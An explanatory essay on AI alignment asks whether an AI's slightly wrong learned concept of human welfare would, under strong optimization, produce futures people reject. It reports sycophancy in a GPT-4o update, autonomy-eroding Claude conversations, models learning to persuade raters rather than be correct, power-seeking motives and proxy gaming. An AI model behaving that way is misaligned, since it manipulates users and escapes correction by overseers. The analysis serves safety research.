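# Fragility of value and an AI's learned concept of caring for humans

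## What it means for an AI to care about humans

Fragility of value is a thesis in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the thesis, a powerful agent that pursues slightly wrong values hard enough will create a world that is nearly worthless by the right values. Popular examples often involve an AI with no interest in people, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. A harder case is an AI that training happened to give some interest in people, but whose idea of what is good for them is slightly wrong.

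In the sense used from here on, an AI cares about some people if a lasting influence on its choices favours their welfare or wishes for their own sake. An AI that treats its users well only because contented users keep it running does not care about them in this sense. A single kind reply drawn out by a clever prompt does not count as care either. An AI could care in this sense without feeling anything.

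### How training shapes what a model tends to do

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes post-training for ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers and then runs reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and their relative weighting shapes the model's final behaviour.

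When developers post-train a language model with reward, they usually constrain it to stay close to its pre-trained version. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one can therefore think of post-training as shifting probability among outputs the pre-trained model could already produce. So if a language model ends up with some concern for people, its idea of a person's welfare probably came from human writing, and reward gave that idea more influence on its choices.

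Developers have only partial control over which idea they strengthen. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its models. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time and measured how much each copy changed on the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would shift the other (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Similarity in the model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted this better, at 0.45. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who rewards "empathy" strengthens whatever lies close to empathy inside the model, which is hard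 to predict from the word itself.

The situations a model meets in training make up its *training distribution*, and situations unlike them are *out of distribution*. Training can only reward behaviour in the situations it contains, so it leaves open what the model will do elsewhere. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recounts. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned the wrong goal, because "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward during training.

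Agents can behave consistently in new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had not fixed how an agent should choose between two objects, yet a single score per object predicted which one an agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs held out for testing. The agents' preferences tended to depend more on shape than on colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. These agents are tiny networks in eight-by-eight mazes, far simpler than a language model, but they show that a learned preference can be stable and coherent even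 when what the agent prefers depends on which feature happened to stand out.

### Many influences instead of one goal

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as a theory of human values, describes what this kind of learning produces. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough such episodes, the person tends, in the right circumstances, to choose things that are good for the friendship. Pope and Turner call such a tendency a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts.

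In this view, a trained AI has many shards and no single goal that governs them. One shard might steer it toward tidy code, another toward polite phrasing, and another toward the welfare of the person in the conversation. Care for humans would be a shard, or a cluster of shards, that stays active across a wide range of situations.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives reinforcement is likely to produce, defines the influence of a "cognitive pattern" as how much the AI's actions depend on it. A highly influential pattern substantially changes the probabilities of actions in many contexts. Reinforcement gives more influence to patterns whose behaviour earns reward, but very different patterns can earn it equally well. An AI might help people because it cares about them, because helping scores well, or because looking helpful now will get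 it power later. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that such motives can produce identical behaviour in training and radically different behaviour afterwards. The original essay adds that when the reward signal is flawed, the motive the developers wanted is usually not the one that earns the most reward.

It is a fairly generous assumption that training produces any care at all. The essay gives some grounds for it, noting that current models keep much of the character that pre-training gave them and that developers can make the intended motives very salient to a model. The follow-up acknowledges that the approach leaves out what an AI might come to want by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more than anything the approach covers.

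### Utility functions, proxies and optimization strength

The fragility thesis grew up with a different picture of an agent, one borrowed from economics and decision theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Faced with several actions, the ideal agent works out the expected utility of each one,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

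which is the utility U of every outcome o, multiplied by the probability that action a leads to o, and summed. It then takes the action with the highest total. A shard is a much more modest thing. It may be silent in most situations, and it need not rank all possible worlds. Whether an AI made of shards would come to act like a maximizer as it grew more capable is a matter of dispute, and shard theorists reply to the fragility thesis that caring about something differs from maximizing a score for it.

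A *proxy* is a measure that someone pursues in place of what they want. Exam marks, for example, are a proxy for learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The trainers wanted correct answers but could reward only answers that seemed correct. The systems became better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

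*Optimization strength* is how widely and effectively an agent searches for the option that scores highest by its own standard. Picking the best of three flats for a friend is weak optimization. Comparing every flat in the country, negotiating with landlords and designing a new building if none will do is much stronger. With three ordinary flats to choose from, a slightly wrong idea of the friend's taste does little harm, since none of them is very strange. A wider search includes options that nobody considered when discussing the friend's tastes.

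### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

An AI that has read most of what humans have written is unlikely to misunderstand human welfare. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett thought this should encourage researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, because they had treated specifying what people value as a hard problem, but he did not suggest that GPT-4 cared about human values.

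Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the best-known of the pessimists, answered in the comments that he had never expected a very capable AI to have trouble *predicting* human judgements. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's model of the world. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell that an actual system like GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, do not yet have a dependable way to answer this.

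A person can understand what someone wants without caring about them. A good con artist knows what the victim wants and fears, and uses that knowledge to get their money. To find out whether the con artist cares about the victim, one would watch what happens when the victim's interests conflict with making money. Liu and colleagues test models in much the same way. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who held that values show themselves most clearly under challenge, they put a model in situations where two values would lead to different actions.

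An AI could write a faultless essay on human flourishing while acting on values slightly different from the ones it describes. It might even know that its care differs from what people want, but knowing this would change its behaviour only if it also cared to some degree about what they want.

### An AI that favours "people doing well"

Suppose developers train a very capable AI, and one small influence among the many it learns favours "people doing well". Reinforcement formed this influence from cases in which people were healthy, were pleased, and thanked the AI for its help. The AI also has other preferences, most of them stronger. This AI is the example throughout.

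An AI's care for humans has a *content*, which is what the AI takes welfare to be, and a *weight*, which is how much that care counts relative to its other preferences. Either can be wrong while the other is right, and it matters which one is wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AI adds its preferences into one score and is choosing a site for a new computing centre. By its other preferences, a desert site is worth 8 and a stretch of farmland is worth 10, but building on the farmland would ruin a town, which accurate care counts as a loss of 40. With weight *w*, the farmland scores 10 − 40*w* and the desert scores 8. The AI spares the town whenever *w* is above 0.05, so a small weight is enough in this case if the content is accurate.

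If the AI's care instead depends only on how satisfied people say they are, the AI could build on the farmland and persuade the townspeople to say they are delighted, which would count as a gain of 5. The farmland then scores 10 + 5*w* and beats the desert at every weight. Giving this kind of care more weight strengthens the AI's preference for the farmland.

An AI's concept of "people doing well" could be slightly wrong in many ways. Three are enough for this discussion, and research on present-day systems makes each easy to imagine.

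An AI's learned care might track expressed satisfaction, because the people in its training cases said thank you. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Before the launch, the company's behavioural evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it.

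The learned care might also omit variety. Each thankful person in the training cases was doing well in some particular way, but reward may have strengthened only what they had in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of 26,000 open-ended questions that people put to chatbots, reports that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the support weak, because much of the measured sameness comes from the answers addressing the same question and the original study had no human baseline. They left open whether the effect is real. A finding in *Artificial Hivemind* about personal taste is closer to the example. Reward models, which learn to score answers in place of human raters, matched human ratings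 less well on answers about which people's tastes differed.

An AI might also learn a kind of care that ignores people's say over their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, give them value judgements that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude wrote a person's romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and even specified how many hours to wait before sending them. A few users later regretted the messages, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in the feedback that users submitted, exchanges with a moderate or severe potential for these effects had above-average approval. Sharma and colleagues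 allow that some people may want to defer to the AI. Even so, an AI that learned to care from users' approval would have no reason to treat their loss of control as a harm.

Ordinary cases would not expose any of these errors. When a doctor cures a patient who goes home grateful, the patient is satisfied, remains a distinct person with their own tastes, and keeps running their own life. An accurate concept of care and the three faulty ones would all approve of that outcome about equally, so training on such cases could not distinguish between them.

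If an AI's concept of caring for people contains an error, and the AI can search much more widely than its trainers did and act on what it finds, would it bring about an outcome that people would reject? Rejecting an outcome here means more than finding it imperfect. A future somewhat less varied than the best one available would be a loss, but most people would probably still accept it gladly. Most would refuse a future in which everyone reports contentment and nobody decides anything, if they understood it beforehand and had a real choice.

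## Complexity of value and fragility of value

Yudkowsky made the classic argument for the fragility thesis between 2007 and 2013, before anyone was training chatbots on human writing. The machines in his examples usually pursue a goal that somebody wrote down. Most of the argument also applies to an AI that has learned to care for humans, though some of the argument's assumptions are less certain in that case.

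### A wish that goes wrong

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its owner only experiences histories in which the outcome occurs. The owner can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome, making some more likely and others less. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

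Suppose fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You show the pump a photograph of her and set it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air, far from the centre of the building. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

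Yudkowsky argues that "get my mother out of the building" sounds much safer than it is. The people we would normally ask share the judgements that rule out blowing up the building, so we don't think to mention them. He compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to make animals breed with restraint because they considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals turned to cannibalism, especially of immature females.

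Adding exceptions to the wish helps little. You want your mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified for the rest of her life. You would reluctantly accept the family dog's death to save her, but probably not a stranger's. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A genie that shared all your criteria would be safe, but you would hardly need to tell it your wish.

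He also notes that some genies are too weak or too stupid to do much damage. A more powerful pump with the same setting might use a nuclear weapon, or fling your mother out of the Solar System. The wish is equally bad in every case, but a more powerful optimizer does more harm.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a failed prediction that AI would not understand human values. As in his reply to Barnett, he says his point was about what an AI *wants*.

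### Complexity: how much there is to get right

*Complexity of value* is the claim that what humans value cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. Yudkowsky states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. He thinks even the shortest program that reproduced all of a person's judgements about outcomes would be long.

The usual evidence for the complexity of value is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, given in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. It includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fair distribution, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. According to the LessWrong entry *Complexity of value*, nobody could write this list as a page of Python code, because the items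 do not reduce to one another and most have no simple definition that picks out the valuable cases. The entry concedes that one cannot prove this without first settling what makes a value judgement correct. Someone who thinks that only pleasure ultimately matters would say that Frankena's list is long because many things bring pleasure.

A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a thread under one of Yudkowsky's later essays, raised a related doubt using Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its function for evaluating positions had about 8,000 parts, but if someone deleted them all, engineers could rebuild something as good or better from the single aim of winning at chess. The commenter suggested that human values might also be just the machinery of some simpler aim, such as reproduction. Another commenter replied by imagining a Deep Blue that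 loved each part for its own sake, and so would have no reason to be pleased when engineers replaced the parts with a better way to win. The reply seems right about people, who go on loving their friends after learning why evolution favoured friendship. Even if a simple process produced human values, people now care about what it produced.

### Fragility: what one omission costs

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* is the best-known defence of the fragility thesis. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. His argument rests on three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one.

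The first mind lacks boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. The second has the feelings that people most enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when none of this has happened. The third values everything humans value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this third mind is possible, because he finds consciousness confusing.

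He claims that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss would leave the future worthless, but not that every omission would be this costly. He also does not expect the result to look evil. An older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, describes it as possibly just a dull, boring loss.

The obvious reply to the first case is that boredom is useful, so any capable agent should avoid repetition. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better ways of getting what it wants. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, arguing that an efficient agent explores only for as long as exploring is useful and then repeats the best thing it has found, whereas people want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. In the comments on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a LessWrong post announcing his 2011 paper of that name, a critic answered that exploration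 would remain useful for a very long time to an agent expanding through the galaxy.

That may well be true, but it does not help much with care for people. Suppose the AI from the previous section, which cares about "people doing well", has a form of care that omits variety. It might be very inventive about rockets and reactors, because inventiveness gets results there. But once it had found the most pleasant possible day, it would have no reason to offer people a different one.

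*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (Yudkowsky, 2013) lists complexity and fragility of value as separate theses. Yudkowsky illustrates fragility with his telephone number. Dialling nine of its ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to somebody who is 90% similar to him. Similarly, an AI with 90% of human values need not produce 90% of the value.

### Why neither claim entails the other

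People often treat complexity and fragility of value as one claim because the early essays argue for both at once. But the telephone number example involves fragility without complexity. Ten digits carry only about 33 bits of information, yet a single wrong digit makes the call fail.

A phone book is complex but not fragile. It holds a lot of information, but if a page goes missing, the remaining pages are as useful as before. One LessWrong commenter thought human values are more like this. A man who likes fishing, snorkelling and watching clouds is still almost the same man if he stops caring about snorkelling, and people change in small ways like this all the time.

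Whether a complex value is also fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose a good life has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an agent sets nine of them to 1 and the tenth to 0. The value of that life is 0.9 if it is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Adding more ingredients makes the description of value longer, but it doesn't make an average more fragile.

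Human welfare probably includes some things that each add a little value and others that the rest depend on. Snorkelling is the first kind. Consciousness is the second, since nothing else on Frankena's list is worth much to somebody who never experiences anything. Variety and a say over one's own life are harder to classify, because most people would give up some of either for enough of something else, but hardly anyone would give up all of it.

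Complex values do not guarantee a complex future. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong essay, describes an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a much stronger wish to fill the universe with matter that feels pleasure and does nothing else. The alien behaves like anybody else while it lacks the means to do this. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent machine, the universe becomes very simple, even though those values are slightly more complex than ours. The essay warns that human values might have a similar component, which nobody notices until someone has the power to act on it.

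### The argument for a learned care

Yudkowsky was already thinking about learned values by the early 2000s. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then giving them the goal of producing it. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. The training examples of happiness would all have been smiling people, so the machine could not learn from them which part mattered. In the same thread about the 2011 paper, one reader passed on the complaint that this was a straw man, because Hibbard had meant something much richer by "happy". He probably had, but it is unclear whether the training examples would have conveyed it.

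The argument for a care that an AI learned can be set out like this:

1. Training gives an AI a care for humans, with enough weight to decide what happens to them.
2. The content of this care differs slightly from what those people value, in a way that the training cases did not reveal.
3. Human welfare has some critical parts. People would reject an outcome that lacked any one of them, however much it contained of the others.
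4. The error in the AI's care removes a critical part, or reduces it almost to nothing.
5. The AI searches very widely and acts on the option that scores highest by its own concept.
6. Among the options within the AI's reach, the highest-scoring one lacks that part, since providing it would use up resources that raise the score more elsewhere.
7. Nobody, including the AI, corrects the concept before the outcome becomes permanent.

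The AI therefore brings about an outcome that people would reject. The minds Yudkowsky imagined in 2009 support the claim that welfare has critical parts (premise 3), and this may be the strongest part of the argument. For the other premises, he mostly assumed an agent that ranks every outcome, picks the top one and cannot be stopped. The AI in the example might satisfy all seven premises if its care tracks only expressed satisfaction, since getting people to say they are content may be easier than giving them good lives.

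Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is more hopeful than its smiling faces example suggests. In the short published version, he concludes that the problem is solvable, though not simply. He recommends that an AI learn and inherit human values in detail, then refine them by reflection. A language model trained on human writing has done something like learning those values, but it has not necessarily inherited them.

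### Fragile to what?

Turner, the co-author of shard theory, thinks much of the debate about whether value is fragile has been confused. Turner treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes by human standards when one thing, such as an AI's goals, changes slightly. Measuring this requires a starting state and an account of how things develop from there. On this view, "value is fragile" has no definite truth value until somebody specifies what is being changed and what happens afterwards.

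One could change at least two very different things: the utility function of an agent that maximizes expected utility, or the training process of an agent that is learning about human values. A small change to training might produce a small change in the learned values, a large one, or none. The consequences of those values can vary just as much. With the same flawed goal, an agent that settles for a fairly good option would do less harm than one that insists on the best. Turner also imagines recommendation algorithms arriving in a society that already managed the effects of such systems well. People there might have given less of their attention to social media, and flaws in how the companies trained the algorithms would have mattered less.

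The Outcome Pump itself shows how much depends on this. The chance that the pump's owner sees an outcome *o* is proportional to

P(o) · (1 − r(o)),

where P(o) is how likely the outcome was anyway and r(o) is the chance of a reset if it happens. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that a firefighter would carry your mother out, and a one in ten million chance that an explosion would throw her clear. If you had asked only for her to be outside, with the same reset chance for both, she would be a million times more likely to leave with the firefighter. The explosion becomes the likely result only if the settings favour distance by more than a million to one. A weak push in a slightly wrong direction mostly yields ordinary rescues, and a very strong push in the same direction yields explosions.

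John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wanted to separate two parts of the problem that Turner treats together. He thinks the important gap is that nobody knows how to measure the size of an error. Two concepts that seem close to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and vice versa, so calling an error small means little without specifying the measure. Liu and colleagues make this worry fairly concrete with their finding that the similarity of two written values hardly predicted how training on one affected the other.

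In their exchange Wentworth also sketched a toy model. Let u(w) be how good a world w is by human standards, and let w* be the best world available. Near w*, moving a distance dᵢ in each direction i lowers the value by approximately

½ · Σ kᵢ · dᵢ²,

where kᵢ is how sharply people's judgement falls off in that direction. Say that k is 0.01 for the colour of people's houses and 10 for how much say people have over their own lives. An error that moves the world by one unit in the first direction costs 0.005, and one that moves it by one unit in the second costs 5. Two errors of equal size differ a thousandfold in cost, so what matters is which directions the AI can move the world in and how much people mind. Wentworth said that the model had a long list of problems. One of them is that the formula is reliable only for short moves, and a strong search may go very far.

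The 2009 essay claims that any future not shaped by human values will contain almost nothing of worth, whether or not AI is involved. Turner also points out that even if nobody is steering toward what humans value, it doesn't follow that there will be almost none of it. Turner suggests this could happen because a decent world takes resources, and most other goals are better served by using those resources differently.

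The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between two things the fragility of value could affect, which are what a superintelligent AI would do with the world after taking it over and whether it would try to take over at all. He thinks Yudkowsky's original discussion is most directly about the first. An AI whose care is slightly off might have little reason to seize power, especially if that is difficult and risky, and then its slightly wrong idea of welfare would never alone determine what happens.

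### Deleting a component and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace, who researches the likely impacts of AI, wrote that she was not convinced by the traditional argument that value is fragile. Its examples all involve leaving something out entirely, such as boredom or consciousness. A person who spent an hour writing out what matters could naturally make that kind of error, but it is less obvious that a system which learned about human flourishing from many examples would. Grace also thinks hand-written descriptions get too little credit. If a hundred people spent a hundred years describing what makes life good, they might come pretty close.

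Grace accepts that neither method would capture human values exactly, but she doubts that any gap between the description and what is truly good means losing everything. We might recognize a world run on somewhat inaccurate learned values as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one we could have imagined after thousands of years of careful thought. She adds that if AI gains influence gradually, people may be able to correct it as they go.

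The objection weakens the step from "slightly wrong" to "missing a critical part". The 2009 examples show that some omissions are disastrous, but they give very little evidence of how often learning produces them. An AI whose learned care gave variety 80% of its proper weight would probably create a world with somewhat too little variety, at least if variety becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

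But learning can also omit a component entirely. The agent that went to the coin's old location had not learned to value the coin at all, even in a distorted form. An error like this doesn't show during training, when the agent behaves perfectly, but it causes complete failure as soon as the coin moves. So an AI's care could be very close to correct in every case that anyone checked and still lack a whole component, if that component never varied independently of something easier to learn. Satisfaction and self-direction, for example, go together in most ordinary cases of helping somebody. But human writing is full of cases where people have one without the other, including novels about contented slaves and drugged utopias, so a model trained on that writing at least has the material to distinguish them.

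### A larger error than a near miss

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, starts from a larger error than the ones in the telephone example. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarizes its core argument as the claim that knowing natural selection or training produced a mind does little to help you predict what that mind will want in circumstances unlike the ones that shaped it. On this view, an AI's eventual wants may have hardly anything to do with human welfare, so it is optimistic to call them "slightly wrong".

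If that is correct, the argument depends less on the fragility thesis, because an AI that wants something quite alien is dangerous whether or not human value is fragile. The argument then rests on a claim about training, for which the evidence is mixed. The agent that ignored the coin supports the claim. However, the agents that Brown and Young trained had preferences that stayed predictable when they encountered unfamiliar objects, which suggests that what a system wants outside its training can be partly predicted.

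Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that testing would reveal the errors. In a passage that appears in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the AI that matters sees itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone, unlike an AI that people can safely test. They compare this to building space probes, which engineers also cannot test in the environment that counts. Those engineers sometimes succeed the first time because they understand exactly what they are building, an understanding that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack. In a near miss, a small error in an AI's care for humans might have no visible effect until the AI has enough power to act on it. This is a reason to doubt that people would notice the error in time (premise 7), but it is not evidence of how large the error is.

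### Do other people's values fail the same test?

None of the seven premises requires the agent to be a machine. Carlsmith argues that the theoretical reasons for expecting fragility, particularly *extremal Goodhart*, are quite general. In extremal Goodhart, a measure that matches its target on ordinary options tends to diverge from it on extreme ones. Without further empirical assumptions, these reasons also apply to differences between two humans' values. If a small error in an AI's idea of welfare is fatal under strong optimization, then giving unlimited power to a kind neighbour could be fatal too, since their idea of welfare surely differs a little from yours.

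A commenter made a similar point under the 2009 essay soon after it appeared. The commenter thought Yudkowsky relied heavily on the psychological unity of humankind, which still leaves a lot of room for variation. A future that preserved human values could still horrify some humans, though it would be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Someone replied that people horrified by a strange but good future might get used to it quite quickly. That is probably true in many cases, but it would be little comfort to someone who thinks that the future contains no real love or freedom, and that getting used to this is part of what is wrong with it.

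Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why other people's values might lead somewhere you would reject. The first is that two people who start with very similar values could end up with quite different *values on reflection*, meaning what each would value after learning and thinking more by their own standards. The second, which is fragility, is that their values on reflection could be nearly the same, but strong optimization could turn the small remaining difference into a large one. The two can occur separately. For example, if a couple disagree about whether to have children, and reflection only hardens their positions, one could find the other's ideal future empty even without extreme optimization.

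The natural reply is that AIs differ from us much more than we differ from each other. All humans have roughly the same brain, the same evolutionary history and broadly similar childhoods. In the 2009 thread, one commenter gave rough probabilities that other minds would share particular human traits. For an evolved alien species, the estimate was high for something like pleasure and pain, medium for a human kind of boredom and low for a sense of humour. For an AI that maximized paperclips, the estimates were medium, low and low. The commenter gave short reasons for only the first two alien estimates, for instance that natural selection can stumble on reinforcement learning more easily than on reasoning about consequences, but the ordering is plausible.

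The reply that humans differ less from one another than from AIs works only if fragility comes in degrees. If any difference in values were fatal under strong optimization, the smaller differences between humans would be fatal too. For the reply to work, there must be an amount of difference that strong optimization does not make fatal, and humans must fall below it while AIs fall above it. But a learned care that is close enough to human values could also fall below it, so one would have to argue about how close a particular AI is. An AI that learned its idea of welfare from human writing is presumably closer than a paperclip maximizer, and it might be closer to the average person than some people are.

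There is also reason to doubt that all humans fall on the safe side. Some philosophers hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter for their own sake. With enough power and no one to stop them, they might have reason to replace people with whatever feels the most pleasure for the least energy. Most people would reject that future as firmly as one made by an AI. In practice, these philosophers lack that power and share the world with others who disagree. Another commenter in the 2009 thread thought this was the crucial point. The commenter agreed that relentless optimization of a single imprecise goal would probably yield a dull universe, but argued that it can happen only if one agent gains an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

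Robin Hanson, the economist who started Overcoming Bias, has objected on broader grounds since the beginning. In the same thread, he wrote that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion, and asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky answered that it looks lucky only because we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us. In 2025, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that the same reasoning would count against almost any large change. Human descendants will also grow up in conditions unlike ours, and over enough generations their values may drift far from ours. Anyone who accepts that drift needs a reason to treat AIs differently, and anyone who rejects it faces a problem that would exist without AI.

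### A narrow target without a faulty machine

One can also think that good futures are a narrow target without assuming that any agent maximizes a faulty goal. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, defended this view in a 2025 series of essays. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future that is free, rich and peaceful by ordinary standards might still capture very little of the possible value, because a single moral mistake could lose most of it. Such a society might, for instance, mistreat digital minds that greatly outnumber its human citizens, or be wrong about whether it is good to create more happy lives.

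One argument for the fragility of value is that the value of a future may behave like a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a society achieves 80% of the ideal on each, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value, even though no single factor goes badly and nobody optimizes for the wrong thing.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, from the same series, illustrates how much this would matter if it were right. It supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if we do survive, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk to survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, adding 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much.

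In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask whether people would steer toward a narrow target anyway. They consider whether, under good conditions, most people with power would work out what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, even a global dictator would have a fair chance of producing a mostly great future. They do not expect convergence this strong, and put more hope in trade and compromise between people who want different things.

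The Forethought essays use a much more demanding standard than the fragility argument needs. A future worth 11% of the best feasible one could be far better than the present, and the people living in it might never wish for another. To show that an AI with a slightly wrong care for humans would produce a future people reject, the fragility argument must show that the target for an *acceptable* future is narrow, and the Forethought essays do not argue that it is. Yudkowsky's three minds are relevant here, since almost nobody would accept an endless repetition of one experience. It remains an open question how often an AI that strongly pursues a slightly wrong goal would produce a future of that kind.

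## Small errors and the conditions under which optimization enlarges them

Whether a slightly wrong goal leads to a future people reject depends heavily on what "slightly wrong" means. Under some precise definitions, optimization cannot enlarge the error.

Let U(x) be how good a plan x really is for people, and V(x) how good it is according to the AI's learned idea of welfare. The AI picks the plan with the highest V. The *regret* of its choice is how much lower U is for that plan than for the available plan with the highest U.

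### An error that stays small everywhere

Suppose V never differs from U by more than some amount e, on any plan whatsoever. Call the AI's choice a and the truly best plan b. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − e ≥ V(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e.

The first step holds because V overrates a by at most e, the second because the AI preferred a to b, and the third because V underrates b by at most e. So the regret is at most 2e. On a scale from 0 to 100 with e = 2, the AI loses at most 4 points. It can lose all 4, for instance if V rates a plan worth 54 and a plan worth 50 both at 52, and the AI chooses the worse one.

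This proof does not depend on the number of plans, so the loss is limited to 4 points whether the AI compares three flats or every possible arrangement of the galaxy. If "slightly wrong" meant wrong by at most 2 points everywhere, the fragility argument would therefore fail. Its premise 6, that the highest-scoring option lacks some critical part of welfare, would be false, because losing a critical part is a loss of far more than 4 points. Anyone who defends the argument must mean a different kind of error.

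### One wrong plan in a million

Now suppose there are a million plans and V is exactly right about all but one of them. That plan is worth 0, but V rates it at 150. The average error is 150 divided by a million, or 0.00015, which is much smaller than an error of 2 points on every plan. Yet an AI that compares all the plans will choose the misrated one.

A weaker search would probably miss it. Suppose the other plans' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the AI draws plans at random, with repeats allowed, then takes the one with the highest V.

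| Plans drawn | Chance of drawing the faulty plan | Average true welfare of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 50 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 90.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 37 |
| All of them | 100% | 0 |

A wider search at first helps by finding better plans, but later hurts by finding plans that score well because of the mistake. The best results come at about a thousand draws. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in agents that learn from reward. Beyond some critical point, more optimization of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective.

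The table also applies to testing. Someone who checks a thousand random plans has the same 0.1% chance of finding the error as a search that draws a thousand random plans. Random tests are a reasonable safeguard against a random search of similar size, but a poor one against an AI that considers far more plans than its testers can, or that searches directly for high scores. This supports premise 2, that the training cases did not reveal the error.

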